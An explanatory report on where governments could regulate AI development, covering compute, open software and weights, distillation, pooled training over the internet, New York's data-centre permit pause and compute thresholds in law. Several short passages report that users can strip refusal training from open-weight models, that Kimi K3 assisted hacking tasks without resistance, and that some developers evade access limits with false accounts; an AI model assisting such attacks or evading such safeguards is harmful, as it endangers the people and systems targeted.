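# Chokepoints for regulating AI development: computing power, developer registration and authentication, and software

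## What AI development needs, and what makes an input controllable

Governments can regulate how people use artificial intelligence or how developers build it. In most industries, governments regulate use by barring the sale of products that fail a standard or by making manufacturers pay for the harm they cause. Rules on development apply before any product exists, so they must target something else, such as a purchase of chips, a building permit or a computation of a certain size. A *control point* is any input or step in AI development at which a government could apply a rule. A *chokepoint* is a control point that few actors hold and that developers cannot easily bypass. AI development has many control points but far fewer chokepoints, and some obstacles may stop only certain developers.

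The case for regulating AI development rests on the weakness of rules on its use. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave two reasons to think that rules on use are too weak against the most severe risks. First, a single copy of a finished model runs on fairly little hardware, so a regulator will miss some copies, and a criminal group or hostile state that steals one will ignore the rules anyway. Second, some harms don't depend on how widely a model is used. If one user gets a design for a new pathogen from a model, the design can spread without the model. They still expect rules on use, but want rules on development as well.

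### How a model is made

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, plus the code that combines them to turn an input into an output. Developers choose a design and a body of data, then build the model from the data through *training*. For a language model, the computer predicts the next word in a passage of text, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over vast amounts of text. After this first stage, developers usually train the model further on smaller sets of chosen examples and human feedback to make it more useful. Further training of an existing model is called *fine-tuning*, and it usually costs a small fraction of what the original training cost. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

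Running the finished model is called *inference*. Producing one answer takes far less computation than training the model, but popular services produce so many answers that inference uses most of the world's AI computing power.

*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run a model. Its basic unit is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total used in training is the usual measure of a model's scale. A *compute threshold* is an amount of compute above which legal duties begin. For example, the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, and some laws define it by a compute threshold.

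Developers spend only a small part of their compute budget on final training runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A competitor who learns which ideas worked can skip much of that work and repeat the result for a fraction of the cost. A limit on compute therefore constrains the first developer to achieve a result more than those who repeat it.

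### The inputs

Sastry and colleagues count three technical inputs (compute, data and algorithms) and add the skilled people who work with all of them. A regulator looking for control points needs a longer list:

- **Compute** comes from specialised chips in data centres, which a developer owns or rents from a cloud provider. The amount behind notable models doubled about every six months and grew some 350 million times over 13 years, mostly because developers bought more chips.
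- **Data** includes text, images, code and human ratings, and also material that other models generate.
- **Algorithms and software** cover the methods of training and the programs that carry them out. Many of these programs are *open-source tools*, freely copyable software for building and running models, such as the PyTorch framework.
- **Trained weights** are the output of training, and they become an input once somebody builds on them. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.
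- **Skilled people** design the model, prepare the data and keep a training run going.
- **Electricity and sites** means land, buildings, cooling, a grid connection and the permits for all of these.
- **Money** pays for the rest.

Compute is the largest cost at three AI developers of very different sizes. By Epoch AI's breakdown, Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on compute for research and development, $2.7 billion on compute for inference and $2.9 billion on staff. Compute was therefore about 70% of its spending. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their figures when they listed their shares in January 2026. Compute took about 57% of MiniMax's spending over three quarters of 2025 and 62% of Z.ai's over half a year.

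### What makes an input controllable

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is unusually easy to govern because it has four properties that the other inputs mostly lack.

The facilities that train frontier models are *detectable* because they are large. Training takes tens of thousands of chips, in buildings as large as several football fields. One cluster that Amazon announced, with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Such facilities show up on satellite images, although an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial plant. A regulator who finds the building still doesn't know which models its machines are training, or whether they are doing AI work at all.

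An input is *excludable* if its holder can keep others from using it. The holder of a chip can disconnect everyone else, and a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. But once data or algorithms are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

*Quantifiability* is the most straightforward criterion. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a known speed and memory. Nobody has a comparable measure of talent. Citation counts, the obvious candidate, favour older researchers and vary by field.

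The last property is a *concentrated supply chain*. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds. Sastry and colleagues were writing in early 2024, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to identify who supplies, funds or works with whom. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure that adds up the squares of all the actors' shares. Its reciprocal is the number of equally large actors that would give the same index. For compute and hardware that number was about 18, in a network of 740 companies, compared with 28 for models, 38 for data and 83 for investment.

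These shares are based on the number of documented relationships, so a small pilot project can count as much as a huge order. Cen and colleagues expect that revenue figures would show more concentration. Their search started from 36 model developers, so coverage is most thorough around those firms. The ranking is still what one would expect from the argument of Sastry and colleagues.

The use of AI chips is less concentrated than their manufacture. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half.

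Two objections apply to the whole framework. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing policies tend to assume, without demonstrating it, that hardware controls are technically feasible. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whatever makes compute easy to meter and deny also makes it easy for a state or a company to monopolise. Sastry and colleagues concede much of this second point, and list the centralisation of power and threats to privacy among the risks of their own proposals.

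The framework lacks a test for whether an input has a substitute. Controlling an input will achieve little if developers can get the same result with something else, even if the input is visible, countable and made in a single factory. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes three ways in which developers now get capability without more training compute. They can let a model reason for longer or try many answers at inference, embed it in software that gives it tools and memory, or compress it until it runs on consumer hardware. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might need only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference at inference. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) raises a similar concern, based on a theoretical model with diminishing returns to scale. In that model, the lead of very large AI models over small ones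 shrinks with time, so a limit on total compute may not stop frontier capability from spreading.

This evidence weakens the case for regulating compute but does not overturn it. Heavy inference also needs compute, sometimes as much as a small training run, and someone has to train the original model before anyone can compress it. Substitutes can also arrive late. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities.

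In the table, "high" always means easier to control. The first four scores for compute, data, algorithms, weights and people come from Sastry and colleagues. The scores for sites and money, and the whole column on substitutes, are rough judgements based on the evidence above and below.

| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated | Hard to replace | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
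| Compute | High | High | High | High | Medium | Physical and countable, but reused weights and extra inference reduce the need for training |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Easy to copy, and models can generate more |
| Algorithms and software | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Published methods and tools stay in circulation |
| Trained weights | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Few firms make the best ones, but open ones follow within months |
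| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Civil liberties limit control, and new experts take years to train |
| Electricity and sites | High | High | High | Low | Low | One refused permit blocks a site, but a builder can choose another |
| Money | Medium | Low | High | Low | Low | Many investors, whose money is interchangeable |

Some of these scores are debatable. "High" concentration for trained weights describes frontier models much better than the many models that anyone can download. Electricity has no substitute, and its low score reflects the range of places to buy it. As for money, an August 2026 analysis of Anthropic's building plans in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. This suggests that a regulator would have to cut off a great many investors to affect any large developer.

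### Three jobs for a control point

A state can use a control point to see what is happening, to trigger duties, or to stop an activity. Sastry and colleagues divide these uses slightly differently, into visibility, enforcement and allocation. Allocation means steering compute towards some projects and away from others.

An input can be useful for one regulatory purpose and useless for another. Electricity demand shows that someone is running a large data centre, but it is a poor trigger for duties about AI models because it reveals nothing about the model. Training compute is a much better trigger because a developer can estimate the total before starting. To stop a developer, however, the state also needs someone who can refuse to supply the compute, such as a chip seller or a cloud provider. The publication of a model's weights is public and could trigger duties for the developer, but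 it comes too late to stop anything because other people then have copies.

The legal tools differ in the same way. *Registration* requires developers to tell the state who they are and what they are building, without needing approval, so it mainly gives the state information. *Licensing* requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a model, so the state can stop a project. Both depend on *authentication*, which means checking that a developer, a customer or a piece of software is what it claims to be. *Know-your-customer* rules, borrowed from banking, require providers to do part of this checking by establishing who their customers are.

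A single control point can sometimes inform the state, trigger a duty, and allow someone to block a training run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* sketches a scheme in which developers notify an authority before they train a highly capable model, and compute providers check for that notification before they grant access to large amounts of compute. The size of the run triggers the duty, and the provider can refuse access. The brief also notes that developers have an obvious way around controls that depend on where the hardware is, because they can rent capacity in another jurisdiction.

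### New York's pause on data-centre permits

New York already has a control on sites, although it wasn't introduced to make AI models safer. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that holds back certain state environmental permits for very large data centres for up to a year. Her press release, published by WebWire as *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, gives electricity bills, the environment, the grid and local communities as the reasons. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), developers had asked by May to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid. More than 8 gigawatts of that had joined the queue in 2025.

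The order applies to facilities that reach 50 megawatts. State officials must write an environmental impact statement on energy, water, air and noise. Until they finish, the environmental department will decide on permits only for applications it had already declared complete. Local permits and existing data centres continue as before, according to *Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers* (2026), a local news report.

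The order is a simple and fast way to stop construction. It relies on a permit that builders already had to get and a number of megawatts that engineers can measure, so the state didn't need to create an agency or define AI. It would be a crude control on AI development, because it covers buildings full of servers that store or process any data and treats a centre that streams films the same as one that trains models. It also exempts facilities used mainly for research, including Empire AI, the state's own AI research consortium, which a rule about dangerous models would have no obvious reason to do.

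Builders can also go elsewhere. New York had not been a destination for the largest data centres, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Maine's governor vetoed a similar measure earlier in the year because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill. Moving could become harder if more states follow New York. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*, reported in October that at least 15 other states were considering a ban or a pause.

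Hochul's Republican opponent in the autumn election, Bruce Blakeman, attacked the pause as hostile to business and a threat to AI innovation. Voters backed the pause two to one in an August poll. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, told Campbell that it preferred the order to a stricter bill from the state legislature, which would cover data centres of 20 megawatts or more and make them produce their own power. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill was still on its way to the governor on 2 December.

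### Four test cases

How well a control works depends on who is trying to get past it. Four developers cover most of the range.

**A large laboratory with its own data centres** needs large quantities of every input on the list. Its buildings, power contracts and staff are hard to hide, so a government can easily find it, but learning what goes on inside is still difficult.

A firm that rents chips abroad may own no chips and have no data center. Its home government sees only an office and some invoices, and the company that could cut off its access is under another state's jurisdiction. Renting alone is not a sign of evasion, since most AI development runs on rented chips.

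A small group fine-tuning a downloaded model needs few chips and little money, because somebody else has already paid to train the weights. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls work less well in this case, and note that cheap changes after training can make a model less safe.

**Volunteers training a model on pooled computers** have no central site and no single customer for a provider to check. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, whose author worked at Anthropic, estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, would have taken roughly 10,000 laptops working for a month, or 600,000 working for one night. The essay called this infeasible at the time because slow connections between distant machines hold training back, and because the 10,000 laptops alone would have cost $24 million, when suitable chips could do the job for under $1 million. It also noted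 that about a million people were mining Bitcoin even though Visa does much the same job more efficiently, so inefficiency may not deter volunteers.

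## What anyone can already download, copy or pool

The programs and much of the data needed to build an AI model are free, and some companies give away finished models that cost them millions of dollars to train. People already have copies of all this and can keep using them whatever a government decides. Chips are the main thing a developer needs that can't be copied. The important number for regulation is therefore how many chips a developer still needs after using everything that is free.

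### Programs, recipes and data

Developers write models in a *framework*, a library of code that describes the model's structure and calculates how each weight should change during training. The most popular is PyTorch, which Meta built and in 2022 handed to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. Google maintains JAX, the main alternative. Anyone can download either one without registering or giving a name.

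A framework alone is enough to train a small model on one chip. For large models, developers also need libraries that divide the work among thousands of chips and synchronize them. Nvidia publishes one such library, Megatron-LM, and PyTorch's developers publish another, TorchTitan. The PyTorch Foundation also hosts DeepSpeed, which does a similar job, and vLLM, which runs finished models. These tools work at very large scale. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how to train a model with about a trillion parameters (weights) on shared public computers in the EU, which engineers had thought unfeasible.

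The next layer is the *recipe*, which consists of the model's design, the mix of data, and the many settings that keep a long training run from failing. Companies usually keep their recipes secret, but the Marin project, which began at Stanford University and is now part of the research organisation Open Athena, publishes everything as it goes. In August 2026 its team, which has ten full-time staff, began training a model with 535 billion parameters. The model is a *mixture of experts*, so it uses only some of its parameters, here 23 billion, for each *token* (a word or part of a word). *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a plan to train it on 18 trillion tokens over about three months, with the design, the data and the predicted results all on the code-sharing site GitHub.

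Marin also publishes its failed experiments, which may be the most useful part. The team first trained a series of smaller models with about 1% of the compute planned for the main run, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report. One measure of stability looked abnormal, so the team changed the training method before starting the large run. A group that copies the tested recipe can skip much of this trial and error.

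Marin has free software, an open recipe and open data, but it still depended on one very rich donor for computing power. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated it, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The run uses 11 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, each with 72 chips, and should take about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP in total, roughly a quarter of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

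Open datasets are the weakest layer. Plenty of web text is free, including two filtered collections: FineWeb-Edu, from Hugging Face, the company behind the main website for sharing models, and DCLM, from a group of academic and industry researchers. But a developer may still have to pay for licensed books, expert-written examples and human ratings. Companies that give away their weights also tend to keep their training data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. A few groups publish everything, including a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers. But outsiders can run and change most open-weight models without being able to rebuild them from scratch.

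### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The last layer is the finished model. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi series, Z.ai's GLM, and models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Running the largest models takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even at four bits per parameter, its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of 44 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier's performance within a year or less.

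Several organisations have measured how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

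For the newest estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days that open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR.

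Government testers have found larger gaps. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Its method comes from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimated the model abilities and benchmark difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. By this measure, DeepSeek's model was about as capable as GPT-5, an American model released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own tests had suggested a gap of only about two months.

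The choice of benchmarks explains much of this difference. On a well-known public test of software engineering, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a test that CAISI built and never published, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, and makers of open models may do so more aggressively. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can lower the scores, making the gap look larger than it is.

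| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best on each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Index of many benchmarks |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Best open models | About 4.4 months | Length of tasks completed |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Days to reach an earlier frontier score |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | 16 benchmarks, some of them private |
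| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | Similar method |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Index of cyber benchmarks |

The July figure comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The last two rows cover only hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on 70 short tasks and also let them attack simulated networks without human help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the network attack. For most of 2025, AISI had measured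 a lag of six to ten months. Barry reached his figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* a few months later, using a newer model from the same company.

A single number is a limited measure of the gap between open and closed models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so one fixed set can't measure the gap fairly over several years. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that a single figure hides which abilities the open models have and which they lack. In hacking, for example, CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. That was well above GLM-5.2's 21%, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model from April, had scored 57%. All these estimates leave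 out models that the leading companies keep for themselves.

All this suggests that the public gets frontier abilities about four to eight months late, and perhaps sooner on tasks that resemble public tests. For a regulator, this delay matters less than the fact that nobody can reverse a release. A company that runs its own closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix a weak safeguard or withdraw the model, but AISI points out that it loses all of these options once it publishes the weights. Users can also remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, though often they don't need to. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3 helped with hacking tasks without any resistance in a joint British and American test.

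### Fine-tuning and distillation

Adapting a model takes much less compute than training one. For each token of data, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. Total training compute is therefore about 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, *N* counts only the parameters used for each token. Fine-tuning uses the same *N* but a far smaller *D*.

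Covenant-72B, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters, is a well-documented case. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026, *Covenant-72B*) first trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens of mostly web text, which by the formula took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. They then fine-tuned it on 14.8 billion tokens of conversations, code, mathematics and other examples, which took about 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1.3% as much. The resulting chatbot followed instructions better than Meta's Llama 2 chat model of similar size. Many people use far less data to fine-tune, only a few thousand examples. With a method called *low-rank adaptation*, they can also leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones, so they need fewer chips.

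In distillation, the training examples come from another model. The developer writes many questions, sends them to a stronger model (the *teacher*), and collects the answers. It then trains its own model (the *student*) to produce similar answers. A developer that has the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word, which carries more information than the answer alone. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the text, but that is often enough to train a student.

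In March 2023, Stanford researchers presented Alpaca, a model they had made by fine-tuning the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by one of OpenAI's models. They paid OpenAI less than $500 for the examples. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight of Nvidia's A100 chips and cost less than $100. Meta had needed about 82,000 hours of A100 time to train that version of LLaMA from scratch, more than 3,000 times the 24 chip-hours used at Stanford. Alpaca answered everyday requests much as OpenAI's model did, though it made plenty of factual errors.

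Distillation has limits. Alpaca was cheap because Meta had already paid for the base model and OpenAI for the teacher. A student model may also match its teacher on common tasks and still fail on hard ones. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest hacking tasks. Distilling a closed model also requires access to it, and its owner can refuse developers an account, although some get around this with false accounts.

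These methods are why a small group with a downloaded model is so hard to regulate. Its training run may be thousands of times too small to cross any compute threshold, and the job looks like any other small customer's to a cloud provider.

### Training over the internet

Volunteers who want to train a model from scratch have a much harder time, mainly because home internet connections are slow. In ordinary large-scale training, many chips process different pieces of text at once, and after each step they must combine their results to update the weights before any of them can continue. This exchange takes less than a second in a data centre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, each exchange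 would take about eight days. Training requires some 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

Standard open training software is poorly suited to pooling volunteers' machines. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, explain that TorchTitan and Megatron-LM assume fast connections and a fixed group of machines. If one machine drops out, the whole job stops and has to restart from the last saved copy, and in a group of volunteers somebody leaves every few minutes.

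The usual solution is to communicate less often and send less each time. In a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, called DiLoCo, each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps before comparing notes with the others. Its inventors found that participants could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Covenant-72B shows how a full round works:

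1. Each participant trains its copy for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.
2. It works out how much each weight has changed since the start of the round.
3. It divides these changes into blocks of 4,096 and keeps only the 64 largest in each block. It saves the rest and adds them in later rounds, so that small changes still count eventually.
4. It uploads the changes it kept, with 2 bits for the value of each and 12 bits for its position in the block.
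5. Everyone downloads the selected updates, averages them and starts the next round from the same weights.

Each block shrinks by a factor of about 146, from 131,072 bits (at 32 bits per number) to 896. Since participants also exchange updates only once every 30 steps, they send over 4,000 times less data than with ordinary training. Each round's exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were busy about 94% of the time.

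Trust is another problem, because anyone could join Covenant's run. A checking program tested whether each update improved the model on a small sample of text, and a blockchain called Bittensor handled contributors' rewards. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, with about 17 in an average round. They were unlikely to have been hobbyists, because each was expected to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are made for data centres.

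Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, came closer to the popular idea of volunteers with home computers. It split the model's layers into seven stages, and each participant held one stage and passed its results to the next. Nobody needed enough memory for the whole model, so people could join with ordinary graphics cards. Over 40 days, 330 machines trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. With the same computing power, the system processed 63% as much text as a normal cluster would have.

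| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Who supplied the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved groups of 8 chips |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 participants |
| Marin (2026, planned) | 535 billion, 23 billion in use | 18 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | One donor |
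| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | One company |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 5 × 10^26 (rough estimate) | One company |

The first three runs in the table took place over the internet. Covenant-72B used more compute than GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so a pooled run has now passed the scale that looked infeasible for volunteers in 2023. But xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model released in July 2025, used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B does about as well on general knowledge tests as Llama 2, from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought people would have been pleased with this sort of model in 2023 or 2024.

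Larger attempts are under way. *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, from TAO Daily, a publication that covers Bittensor, reported a pooled run with more parameters than Covenant-72B, although parameters alone don't show how much compute it used. Announcements in this field deserve some caution. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans to train a trillion-parameter model on the part of the network that had produced Covenant-72B. A finished model from that part, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has 10 billion parameters. Its planned successor has 110 billion, but the copy greyAll posted in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* still had random, untrained weights.

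How much further can pooled training go? Epoch AI found that the largest runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, pooled training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will. Slow connections are a problem that better methods can probably solve, but somebody still has to supply the chips. It used two earlier projects to guess how many people might contribute:

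- **Folding@home**, in which volunteers lent their computers to study proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. A network that fast could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is around the level of GPT-4, and twice the EU threshold.
- **Bitcoin** runs on roughly $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data centre capable of a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which was frontier scale when Epoch AI made the estimate in December 2025.

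From these it concluded that pooled networks could grow by 30 to 3,000 times but would not reach the frontier this decade. The upper figure seems optimistic. Bitcoin miners invest because they earn a currency they can sell at once, and it isn't clear that a share in an AI model would attract as much money. Mining machines are also useless for training, so all the equipment would have to be new. Going from one participant to eight with DiLoCo also lowers performance about as much as cutting the compute by a third, and Epoch AI roughly projects that 10,000 participants would need six times the compute of a normal run.

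Pooled computers may matter more for changing open models than for training new ones. A common way to improve a model's reasoning is to have it attempt many problems and then train it on the attempts that succeed. Producing the attempts takes most of the chip time, and separate machines can do it with very little communication. The company Prime Intellect improved an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters this way, using hundreds of scattered machines. BigScience's *Petals* lets volunteers pool consumer graphics cards to run and fine-tune open models of up to 405 billion parameters. Each volunteer hosts part of the model, but the system produces only a few words per second.

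Some pooled runs still have points of central control. Covenant's participants exchanged their updates through storage from Cloudflare, a large American company. Pluralis ran a single gatekeeper program that every machine had to go through to join its run. A government could pressure Cloudflare or Pluralis, though a determined group could probably find another storage service or run its own gatekeeper abroad.

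Large companies have their own reasons to spread training over several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this practice from community projects in which nobody is in charge. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlined a run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expected companies to build bigger single sites first. Splitting a run this way would make its size harder to judge from outside, but it would still involve a dozen very large buildings and one owner whom the government could question.

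### Open tools, open weights and the need for chips

Open tools and open weights weaken a regulator's position in different ways. Developers need nobody's permission to use open tools, but they still need chips. Marin is the clearest example. Its team had the programs, the recipe and the data, but could not train a model at that scale until someone gave it the hardware. A government that controls chips therefore keeps most of its power over people who train large models from scratch, even if all their software is free.

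Open weights also remove much of the need for chips, because somebody else has already done the expensive training. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 each, using fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. Controls on training compute would not stop someone from doing this with a copy they had already downloaded. Chip controls could still delay the next generation of open-weight models, since companies have to train the models before releasing them. Some governments are considering rules on the software or the weights themselves, but these would have to reach copies that are already all over the world.

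## Compute thresholds: counting operations and drawing the line

A compute threshold determines which developers have legal duties. Developers may still train models above it, and crossing it doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires an online platform to assess the risks it creates for society only if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A platform with 44 million may be just as risky, but the regulator needs a line somewhere, and users are easy to count.

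Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use this comparison in a careful defence of compute thresholds. They argue from three premises: training compute tracks a model's capabilities, those capabilities track the risk it poses, and developers can work out the compute early and cheaply. They conclude that a threshold should pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models should then determine most of the safeguards. To judge the premises, it helps to know how developers count operations and what the laws require them to include.

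### Estimating the total

The formula from the previous section, *C* = 6 × *N* × *D* (six times the parameters times the training tokens), gives very different results for two well-known models from 2024:

- **Llama 3.1 405B**, from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.
- **DeepSeek-V3** uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens: 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

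Meta's model is at nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and DeepSeek's is at a third of it. If the formula used all 671 billion of DeepSeek's parameters, it would give about 6 × 10^25, well above Meta's figure. For Marin's 2026 model, with 23 billion active parameters and a planned 18 trillion tokens, the formula gives 2.5 × 10^24, slightly less than the published estimate of 2.7 × 10^24.

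The formula is approximate because it leaves out some operations, mainly those that relate each word to the rest of the text. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared it with a more detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B. The detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25 operations, so the simple formula was only about 6% too low.

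Developers can also start from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, they would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

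Heim and Koessler estimate computing costs of about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26, assuming rather optimistic 2024 prices. These figures exclude staff and all experiments before the final run.

### The lines in law

| Law | Line (operations) | What counts | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Everything meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | The Commission can add models below the line, and developers above it can object |
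| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 | The original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | More duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California | As in California |
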